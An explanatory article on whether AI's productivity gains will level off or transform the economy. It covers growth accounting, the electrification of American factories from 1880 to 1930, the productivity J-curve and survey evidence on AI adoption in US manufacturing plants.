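# Will AI's productivity gains level off or transform the economy? The arguments and their historical precedents

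## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work, machinery and other inputs. In the long run it determines how fast incomes can rise, since people can only work so many hours. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived economists' debate about productivity, especially since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a system that writes text and computer code on request. Some economists expect AI to follow the course of electricity and the computer, with a slow start, some years of faster growth and then a return to ordinary growth. Others expect it to lift growth to rates that no rich country has ever sustained, because it may take over work that has always needed people, including invention.

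Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add no more than 0.66 percent to US productivity over ten years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) describes an extreme case in which US output is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, but attaches no probability to it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

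Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a gain in productivity over a whole decade, which averages less than 0.07 percent a year. The 15 percent is annual growth in total output, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, calculates it by dividing real output (output adjusted for inflation) by the hours that everyone worked to produce it, according to its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook. The ratio rises when technology improves, when workers become more skilled, or when firms buy more equipment. For example, a haulage company can raise its output per hour by giving every driver a bigger lorry, even if no new technology is involved.

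Total factor productivity (TFP) strips out the bigger lorry. It compares output with labour and capital together, so TFP growth is whatever output growth remains after the growth of both has been counted. Economists calculate it by growth accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957. Solow began with a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. Following how each of these changes over time gives an identity:

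*growth of output = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)*

The weights are each input's share of income because, in a competitive market, an input earns the value of what it adds. If capital earns 30 percent of all income, 1 percent more capital should yield about 0.3 percent more output. The method also assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), which makes the shares add up to one. Statisticians can't observe TFP growth directly, so they calculate it as the output growth that measured inputs don't account for. It therefore also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and measurement error.

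Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides turns the identity into one about labour productivity:

*growth of output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth of labour composition)*

Labour composition is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' term for the mix of skills and experience in the workforce. The capital term matters a good deal for AI because extra capital, such as data centres, raises output per hour even if TFP doesn't rise. The same forecast therefore looks smaller when it is given as TFP growth rather than as growth in output per hour.

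### Why a fast-growing technology can barely move the total

Growth accounting also shows how much a single technology contributes to growth, which is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its growth rate. Its share of costs equals its share of income because the method assumes that payments to labour and capital use up all income. Oliner and Sichel (1994) applied the method to computers in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, which divided the growth of US private nonfarm business output from 1970 to 1992 among its sources.

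| Source of growth | Share of income (percent) | Growth per year (percent) | Contribution (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 0.6 | 27.6 | 0.16 |
| Other capital | 29.1 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| Labour hours | 70.3 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| TFP | – | – | 0.67 |
| Total output | – | 2.77 | 2.77 |

(They worked year by year and then averaged, so the columns multiply and add up only approximately.)

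The stock of computers grew by more than a quarter every year for two decades but added only 0.16 of a percentage point to annual economic growth. Other capital grew about an eighth as fast and added six times as much. Computers added less because they were a small share of capital. As late as 1993, they made up just 2 percent of the value of US business equipment and buildings.

Income shares may miss benefits that spill over to firms that never paid for them. To test this, Oliner and Sichel made the extreme assumption that capital's true effect on output was more than three times its share of income. Computers' contribution rose from 0.16 to 0.32 of a percentage point, which is still small. The 0.16 figure may also be too high, since firms without computers would have spent some of the money on other machines.

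Gross output can also overstate the benefit of a technology that wears out quickly. Oliner and Sichel imagine a machine that would double the measured US output of the time by making $6 trillion of goods a year, but would cost $6 trillion to replace at the end of each year. People would have nothing more to consume. Computers lost about a quarter of their value every year, and after allowing for that loss, Oliner and Sichel cut their estimate of computers' contribution to 0.06 of a percentage point.

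But shares can grow. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel expected computers to remain a small part of the capital stock, so they didn't expect computers to raise growth much. After growth picked up, they ran essentially the same calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), this time including communication equipment. They attributed about two-thirds of a one-point rise in productivity growth to the use of information technology and to efficiency gains in making computers. Their formula was sound in 1994, but their guess about the future share was wrong, and anyone who applies the formula to AI has to make the same kind of guess.

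### What makes a technology general-purpose

Both sides of the AI debate rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology, whose three traits come from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General Purpose Technologies*, by Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), calls these traits pervasiveness, improvement and "innovation spawning". Such a technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and lowering costs for its users, and makes it easier to invent and produce other things.

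These traits fit the arithmetic above. As a technology spreads, it accounts for a larger share of costs. As it improves, it gets cheaper, so firms install more of it. The inventions it prompts raise productivity in industries that may have had nothing to do with creating it.

Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that the label is a matter of degree, because most technologies have each trait to some extent. Even their two main examples differ in how strongly they show the traits. Electricity spread through American industry more evenly than computers did, while the price of information technology fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had.

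Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Their evidence that the technology keeps improving is the easiest to check. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs, could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing power therefore fell by 24 percent a year for 17 years. The researchers are less sure that ordinary firms will reorganise themselves around AI, as earlier general-purpose technologies required.

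### The early plateau and the late plateau

A technology can have all three traits and be in use at firms for years before measured productivity rises. This period is the early plateau. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of America's electric era to 1894 and find that productivity growth fell at first and picked up only after 1915. Part of such a delay may only reflect mismeasurement, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve.

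The late plateau comes at the end of a technology's life, when its gains have been used up. Growth returns to normal, but output is permanently higher than it would have been without the technology. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, takes this view of past technologies, saying that long cycles of growth follow the emergence, full use and exhaustion of general-purpose technologies. It calls this perhaps the best explanation for why US labour productivity growth fell from 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6 percent a year afterwards.

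Commentators often confuse gains that are still to come with gains that are already over, because weak productivity growth looks the same in the data in both cases. The obvious way to tell them apart is to look at adoption. If firms are still taking up the technology, the largest gains should lie ahead. Jovanovic and Rousseau applied this test to computers in 2003. Adoption was still rising, so they judged that the computer era was not over and expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s.

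That has not happened so far. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson puts US labour productivity growth at nearly 3 percent a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The boom Jovanovic and Rousseau were expecting was already mostly over. Rising adoption is some evidence of future gains, but growth slowed despite it in the one recent case where economists could try the test.

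People on both sides also overestimate how much they can conclude from an early plateau, because either a modest or an enormous payoff could follow a delay.

### Level effects, growth effects and the arithmetic of rates

The deeper disagreement is over whether AI will have a level effect or a growth effect after the delay. A level effect is a one-time rise in output per hour, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in its growth rate.

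Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year. One invention would raise its output by 10 percent over a decade and then add nothing more. Another would permanently add a full percentage point to annual growth. After ten years, either one would have left the economy about 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, so an observer with good data could not tell which invention it had. After fifty years, the economy would still be 10 percent richer with the first invention, but 63 percent richer with the second.

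Past general-purpose technologies seem to have had level effects. Syverson estimates that they raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which compounds to a permanent productivity gain of about 10 to 35 percent. According to AI Frontiers, sceptics likewise argue that such technologies make countries permanently richer without making them grow permanently faster.

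Baily and colleagues, on the other hand, credit general-purpose technologies with long-lasting effects on growth. The two descriptions are similar, because a technology that keeps improving and prompting inventions produces a series of level effects, and the economy grows faster for as long as the series continues. The main question is whether it ends. Baily and colleagues also caution that the gains from earlier digital technology, including older forms of AI, may be fading, in which case generative AI must replace them before it can add anything to the trend.

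A machine that speeds up research does not necessarily raise growth permanently. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Their model also stops in 2030, so the 15 percent is a rate the economy reaches in one scenario, and they make no claim about how long it could last.

Forecasters often state a total increase ("output will double") when readers want an annual growth rate. The annual rate is the multiple raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise over the same period requires 16.6 percent a year. Because growth compounds, a rate only about three and a half times as high produces five times the final output.

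An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 15 percent doubles in about five. (Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the Korinek scenarios, gives 4.5 years for the latter, which is slightly too short.) Economists usually reserve "explosive growth" for about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the modern world rate. At 30 percent, an economy doubles every 2.6 years and is 51 times its original size after 15 years.

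Small differences in growth rates also add up. Syverson puts US productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the difference lasted a decade, income per head would be 7 percent higher than at the 2010s rate.

### The history that each side cites

People who expect a long wait cite steam, which took decades to noticeably raise British growth, the electric motor, which did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them, and the computer before 1995. Those who expect a levelling-off most often cite the computer boom that faded after 2004 and farming, which became vastly more productive but shrank as a share of the economy. The sceptics' broadest evidence is that US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through all these inventions. The growth economist Charles Jones sets out this evidence in *A.I. and Our Economic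 Future* (2026), although he thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible.

The case for acceleration draws on a longer stretch of history, in which growth was close to zero for most of the human past and then rose sharply. Its supporters also claim that AI differs from other technologies. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) argue in *Machines of mind* that AI speeds up innovation as well as making workers more productive. Both sides cite the Industrial Revolution. AI Frontiers lists it among the one-time jumps after which growth settled down, while believers in explosive growth treat it as proof that the growth rate can change.

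## Waiting for reorganisation: the electrification of factories, 1880 to 1930

American manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, but factory productivity did not start growing rapidly until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this gap famous. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) offered it as a precedent to economists puzzled that computers had spread so widely without raising measured productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in History News Network's retelling of the argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity had made business more efficient.

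David argued that motors paid off only once owners had reorganised their factories around them, which took decades. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Warren Devine had already worked out what the reorganisation involved, using the engineering journals and society debates of the period to trace how power got from the engine to the machine.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned all the machinery through line shafts. These were iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from there down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

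All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through them.

The first manufacturers to install large electric motors changed as little as possible. They put a motor where the steam engine had been and belted it to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity appealed to manufacturers because a wire could bring cheap power from a dam upriver. Steam usually remained cheaper for large plants with no such source nearby.

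In the 1890s engineers began to adopt group drive, dividing the shafting into short line shafts. Each motor turned one shaft, which served one department or one set of related machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could run one department overtime without turning the shafts in the others. They could also put departments in places that a central engine could hardly have powered. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building. Devine doubts that anyone would have chosen that plan if belts had needed to carry the power round the corners.

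Unit drive went further by giving every machine its own motor, which made the shafts and belts unnecessary. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, so workers spent less time moving half-finished goods. Cranes could travel overhead in any part of the building, and workers could take portable power tools to large pieces of metal instead of hauling the metal to a machine. Motors held a steadier speed than slipping belts, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

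### Why cheaper power was the smaller gain

Salesmen first promoted motors as a way to save coal, and group drive did typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Cutting that by a quarter lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. The full cost of driving machinery, including the equipment and the labour to look after it, was probably about 5 percent of production costs. As with early computers, the share was so small that even free power would have made little difference.

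The gains in output were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. They often got 20 or 30 percent more output, and sometimes more, from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told engineers that he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

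These reports came from firms pleased enough with their motors to talk about them at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. Still, the gap between a saving of under 1 percent and a gain of 20 percent is too wide for enthusiasm alone to explain.

Wengenroth's *How They Won the Market* (1993) likewise argues that electric drive could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, so it had to offer advantages that steam could not easily match. Early enthusiasts hoped it would revive small workshops and crafts, but the manufacturers Devine quotes found its advantage in the layout of the factory.

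### Why the change took so long

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show that the spread of electricity was a poor predictor of productivity gains. The first column of figures gives electric motors' share of the power that drove factory machinery. The other two are indexes by the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive (percent) | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
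|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

From 1899 to 1919, electricity took over more than half of the work of driving factory machinery, and output per hour rose by 28 percent. Over the next ten years, electricity's share rose by only 25 percentage points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent.

One reason for the mismatch is that the electric share doesn't distinguish between a factory with one large motor turning its old shafts and a factory with a motor on every machine, though only the second can rearrange its floor. David's argument depends on the spread of unit drive, and nobody collected figures on that at the time. Devine concludes from indirect evidence that unit drive became the usual system only after the First World War. In 1926, for example, a General Electric engineer was still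 recommending group drive for many uses.

The capacity of factory motors and engines also grew much faster than other capital after about 1920. That fits a switch to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, because each motor must be able to handle its machine's heaviest load. A motor that drives a group only has to meet the average load, since the machines rarely all need full power at once. Together, the individual motors often had five to seven times the capacity of the single motor that could have driven the same group.

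David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the fact that it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a building full of shafting would compare its running costs with the entire cost of a new plant, so even a much better plant might not be worth building. Owners therefore often added motors to their existing equipment, which gave them cheaper or more convenient power but not a new layout. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, spread more easily among firms that were building new factories anyway, as many did in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

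Toolmakers also slowed the switch to individual motors, because they had always built lathes and drills with pulleys for a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their product lines for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

Electricity also had to become cheap and easy to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Large steam turbines then cut the utilities' costs, and new regional companies, regulated by states and largely free of control by individual towns, could spread those costs over many more customers. According to David and Wright, real electricity prices fell substantially after 1914–17. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of factories' motor capacity. Small firms that could not have afforded a generator could now design their buildings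 around purchased power.

Even then, buying a motor didn't automatically make a factory more productive, and owners needed help to use motors well. So in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free.

### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to inputs of labour and capital) grew by less than 1 percent a year. David and Wright report that it then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

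The gains were also spread widely across industries. David and Wright use an analogy from the economist Arnold Harberger, who compared some productivity growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and some to mushrooms, which spring up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. They judge that growth in the 1920s was like yeast. TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the 1910s. A cause at work in nearly every factory would produce this pattern, and electric power is an obvious candidate.

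David and Wright acknowledge another possible explanation, a change in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this, and laws in the 1920s then closed it off. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and tried harder to keep experienced workers.

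In the 1920s, output per hour and output per unit of capital both rose, and industries with larger gains in one tended to have larger gains in the other. Expensive labour alone does not explain the rise in both, because it should have led firms to replace workers with machines, raising output per hour but lowering output per unit of capital. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the new approach to labour reinforced each other. A factory that ran as one continuous flow was easy to disrupt, so it needed reliable workers, and individual motors gave those workers more control over their machines.

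### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

The reports that Crocker collected allow a rough check. If every American factory had switched to unit drive in the 1920s and raised its output by 30 percent with the same workers, that would explain less than half of the 72 percent rise in output per hour. The assumption is generous, since some factories had switched earlier and others had not switched by 1929.

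*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) attributes a much smaller share of productivity growth to electricity in the economy as a whole. It rebuilds the productivity accounts of the US private economy from 1899 to 1941, with separate figures for 38 industries. In the 1920s, the manufacturing industries that added motors fastest, relative to hours worked, also had the largest acceleration in TFP growth. From this relationship, the paper estimates that electricity added 0.16 of a percentage point a year to TFP growth in the private economy through its effects on other manufacturers. The electrical industries' own improvement added another 0.07, bringing the total to 0.23, or about 14 percent of the economy's TFP growth of 1.63 percent a year.

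Manufacturing as a whole supplied about three quarters of that 1.63 percent, so most of the surge in factory productivity has some other explanation in these accounts. Over the whole period from 1899 to 1941, wholesale and retail trade, railroads and farming were the three largest contributors to TFP growth. Bakker and colleagues credit the breadth of American growth to an educated workforce, heavy research spending and competition that drove out inefficient firms.

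The 14 percent is a weak estimate, however, and Bakker and colleagues themselves advise caution about it. It could be too low, because comparing industries captures only the benefits that differ between them. If electrification improved nearly every factory, as David and Wright's yeast comparison suggests, the method misses the gain they shared. The estimate could also be too high, because well-run industries may have bought more motors and improved faster for unrelated reasons.

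Data on individual factories would help distinguish between these possibilities, but the manuscript records of the US Census of Manufacturing have not survived, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). Most of the debate therefore rests on averages for whole industries. The paper studies North Carolina, using reports that the state published between 1905 and 1926.

The economic historian Alexander Field raised a different objection in 2003, calling the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. That would put the peak after most factories had electrified. Bakker and colleagues reject the claim because the older data Field used did not fully count the rise in workers' education, so his estimate of technological progress included some of education's effect. They put TFP growth at 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, below the 1.98 percent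 of 1948 to 1960 and the 2.21 percent of 1960 to 1973.

The dispute is partly about whether the economy still had idle capacity in 1941. Field thinks it did and adjusts the growth rate upwards. Bakker and colleagues take the 10.6 percent rise in hourly manufacturing pay that year as a sign that it did not.

On these figures, Field is wrong about the century, but productivity in the private economy still grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s. This matters for anyone who uses electrification as a guide to AI. The surge of the 1920s was very large inside factories, but they produced only about a quarter of the private economy's output. Even there, the surge didn't last. David and Wright put manufacturing TFP growth at about 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937.

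### Did other countries have the same experience?

If electricity caused the American surge, countries that electrified later should have had their own surges later. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, tested this on four countries. Britain, Germany and Japan ran about ten to fifteen years behind the United States in using electricity in factories. The table gives the growth of labour productivity in manufacturing in each country. (The Japanese series counts workers and ignores changes in their hours.)

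| Country | Earlier period | Growth per year (percent) | Later period | Growth per year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1906 | 1.3 | 1906–1929 | 2.2 |
| Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.3 | 1929–1937 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 1896–1927 | 0.9 | 1927–1938 | 3.1 |
| Germany | 1902–1913 | 2.7 | 1925–1938 | 2.8 |

Britain and Japan fit the prediction well, but Germany does not. Its factories improved no faster between the wars than they had in their best years before 1914. Ristuccia and Solomou blame the aftermath of the war, hyperinflation, the Depression and heavy state control of the economy. They conclude that electricity was possibly necessary for faster growth but "by no means a sufficient condition". That is reasonable, but with only four countries, one could find a plausible explanation for almost any exception.

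*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), a later paper by the same two economists, is less favourable to David's argument. It adds France to the analysis and finds no general productivity boost from electric power. The gains varied so much between countries and industries that the two economists doubt whether the label "general-purpose technology" helps to predict growth.

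David and Wright had already accepted part of this. In their comparison, Britain's manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, still far below America's 5 percent. They suggest that American firms had more experience of managing expensive labour, and that American high schools were producing more of the adaptable workers the new factories needed. On this account, electricity made the gains possible and local conditions determined their size. The defence is plausible, but it makes the precedent less useful to a forecaster, who would have to know those conditions in advance.

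### No standard length for the delay

Economists disagree about how long this delay lasted. Counting from the first factory motor in 1883 to the surge of 1919 gives 36 years. Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates, 1894 and 1915, give 21. Ristuccia and Solomou find that the American productivity trend was already accelerating from 1906, and that part of the boom of the 1920s was an ordinary cyclical upswing. Their date would shorten the wait after the first motor to 23 years, and would mean that the acceleration began when electricity drove less than a quarter of factory machinery.

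The causes of the delay are clearer than its length, and each had its own timetable. Old buildings had to wear out or lose their value, toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and utilities had to bring down the price of power. The end of mass immigration, which was unrelated to electricity, gave employers a further reason to change.

Some of these delays were shorter for countries that started late. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright argue that Britain could move quickly because Americans had already made the early mistakes. They cite evidence that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread as far through British manufacturing as through American. But Ristuccia and Solomou found that Britain's electricity use per worker in 1938 had only reached the American level of the early 1920s.

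David continued to defend the comparison between the dynamo and the computer, and in a later paper he answered sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. But he never claimed that computers would follow the dynamo's timetable. *Computer and Dynamo* calls the transition contingent and path-dependent, meaning that its course depends on events and earlier choices that could have gone differently.

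David and Wright point out that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric power had in American factories around 1900, but they warn against making much of this, since two technologies can reach similar levels of adoption for different reasons. In their view, the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not whether or when a productivity surge would follow. Individual factories also changed at different speeds. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

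## Investment that the statistics miss: the productivity J-curve

Factory owners who rebuilt around electric motors had to plan new layouts and retrain their workers before they saw any benefit. Official statistics count new motors and buildings as investment, but most planning and training as running costs. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that measured productivity is therefore too low while firms adapt to a new general-purpose technology, and too high once they have adapted. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

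If the J-curve argument is right, some of the gains that seem to be missing during an early plateau already exist but the statistics leave them out, and part of the boom that follows comes from mismeasurement. Weak productivity figures would then be poor evidence that AI isn't working, and strong figures some years later might exaggerate its effect.

### How reorganisation drops out of the accounts

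Suppose an insurance company takes 50 of its 1,000 employees off their normal work for a year to redesign its claims department around AI. The company handles about 5 percent fewer claims for the same wages, so its measured productivity falls by about 5 percent. But the 50 employees have been creating a new way of working that should be useful for years. In the essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson points out that if such a team had built an office instead, the accounts would have included it in output.

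Intangible capital consists of lasting assets that have no physical form. The US national accounts include some of it, such as software and research, but mostly leave out training, new business processes and organisational know-how.

The error reverses once the new department is running. The 50 employees go back to handling claims, and everyone works faster because of the redesign. The redesign is now an input, as a new machine would be, but statisticians have no record of it. They see more output from the same recorded labour and capital and attribute the whole difference to TFP.

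Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) set out the algebra in the first version of *The Productivity J-Curve*. It makes two corrections to ordinary growth accounting. Uncounted investment is part of output, so its growth raises true output growth in proportion to its share of output. Uncounted capital is an input, so some of the growth that statisticians attribute to TFP really comes from it. To a first approximation:

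*true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (uncounted investment's share of output × its growth) − (uncounted capital's share of income × its growth)*

The table applies this formula to an imaginary economy in which true TFP growth is 1.5 percent every year.

| | Early phase | Late phase | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment's share of output (percent) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Growth of uncounted investment (percent per year) | 30 | 2 | 2 |
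| Uncounted capital's share of income (percent) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Growth of uncounted capital (percent per year) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| True minus measured TFP growth (percentage points) | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| Measured TFP growth (percent per year) | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.56 |

In the early phase, spending on reorganisation is rising by 30 percent a year, so the missing output would add 0.9 of a percentage point to growth (3 percent of 30). Firms have built up little uncounted capital so far, and it accounts for only 0.2 of a point (2 percent of 10). The official figures therefore understate TFP growth by 0.7 of a point.

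In the late phase, spending has nearly levelled off, and the missing output would add only 0.06 percentage points to growth. But firms now have much more uncounted capital, which contributes 0.6 points of growth that the official figures attribute to TFP. On balance, the figures overstate TFP growth by about half a point. The error almost disappears once investment and capital both grow at 2 percent a year.

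Official figures would show TFP growth rising from 0.8 to 2.0 percent, although the true rate never changed. A forecast that growth would stay at 2.0 percent would prove too high a few years later.

The model also assumes that the later gains, discounted to the present, equal the cost of the investment. That may hold on average if firms judge well, but a company whose redesign fails goes through the dip in productivity without the later gains.

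### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Nobody records most of this investment, so economists have to infer it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson do this using companies' stock market values. Suppose a company spends $1 million on computers and another $4 million worth of staff time on learning to use them well. Its books show $1 million of new assets, but investors who understand what it has built should value the company at $5 million more than before. Each recorded dollar then corresponds to five dollars of market value, a ratio economists call the multiplier. The four extra dollars are an estimate of the hidden capital.

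Brynjolfsson and colleagues first tried the method on research spending, using data on US listed companies from 1961 to 2017. They estimated how much a company's market value rose with its ordinary assets and with its accumulated research spending. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, as expected if the books record such assets properly, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with two to three dollars.

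They had no similar company data for software and computer hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10. This was guided by a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. The table gives the results from the 2018 version.

| Type of capital | Market value per recorded dollar | Corrected TFP level compared with the official one | Error in official TFP growth around 2016 |
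|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 2 to 3 (estimated) | Almost the same | Almost none |
| Software | 10 (assumed) | 18.2 percent higher | Understated by 0.86 points a year |
| Computer hardware | 10 (assumed) | 4.4 percent higher | Overstated by about 0.2 points a year |

Research comes with a good deal of unmeasured capital but causes almost no error in measured productivity growth. Companies have invested in it steadily for decades, so the missing output and the missing input roughly cancel out. Software investment was still growing faster than the capital stock, which put it in the early phase of the J-curve. Hardware investment had slowed, so the official figures had begun to overstate productivity growth.

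In the published article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure once they counted the hidden capital that goes with software and hardware. In the 2018 version, which also covered research, the gap was 22 percent. The correction shrank by more than a quarter between the two versions, although the method was broadly the same.

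The multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. The 2002 estimate of $12 had a standard error of about $4, so a true value of 5 would not be very surprising. Lowering the multiplier from 10 to 5 would reduce the hidden investment for each recorded dollar from nine dollars to four, which would shrink the correction to each year's growth by more than half. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), who include two of the three economists behind the earlier estimate, concede in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* that good measures of this kind of capital "have remained elusive".

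Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to training or reorganisation. A company can be worth more than its assets cost because it faces little competition, or because investors are too optimistic. The estimated multiplier for research rose and fell with the stock market. The method would be close to circular if applied to AI companies during an investment boom. Investors would pay high prices because they expected AI to pay off, and economists would take those prices as evidence that firms had already built something valuable.

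Even if the estimates are right, they don't explain the disappointments that made the idea attractive. Economists were already puzzled in the 1980s that computers had not raised productivity, but the corrections for software and hardware become noticeable only in the 1990s. They also don't explain the slowdown after 2004. In the 2018 version, official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell by more, from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, because the official figures had missed more growth during the boom than after it.

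### What happened when American factories adopted AI

The national estimates give little evidence of whether individual firms go through a dip. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) looked for one in individual factories. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions on AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturers for 2021. Plant managers reported how far they relied on AI in six areas of work, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. They also reported which technologies they used, such as machine vision, which inspects products through a camera.

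*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of the about 28,500 plants surveyed used any AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the AI it covered mostly recognises patterns and makes predictions. A chatbot that helps someone write emails may need far less reorganisation.

McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared it with each plant's performance. Before any adjustments, plants that used more AI did better, but the advantage faded when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also accounted for management, skills, other digital technology and the amount of capital, plants that used more AI did slightly worse. AI use one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between plants) was associated with 1.33 percent lower TFP.

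This result changes sign depending on which differences the researchers control for, so it is not strong evidence by itself. They argue that any remaining bias probably makes the loss look smaller than it is, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI and would have been more productive anyway.

To deal with such differences, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much AI a plant uses but has no other connection with its productivity. They used whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI, which about 12 percent did. Plants whose managers did not name this barrier used slightly over 8 percent more AI. The researchers assume that this expertise has no separate effect on how well a factory runs. With this method, a rise of one standard deviation in AI use lowered TFP by about 44 percent.

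That figure applies only to plants whose decision about AI depended on having the expertise, so it is not an estimate of the loss at a typical plant. Plants that were well placed to benefit would have adopted AI anyway. The method also magnifies small differences. If 8 percent more AI means 0.08 of a standard deviation, a TFP gap of about 5 percent between the two groups of plants would produce the 44 percent figure.

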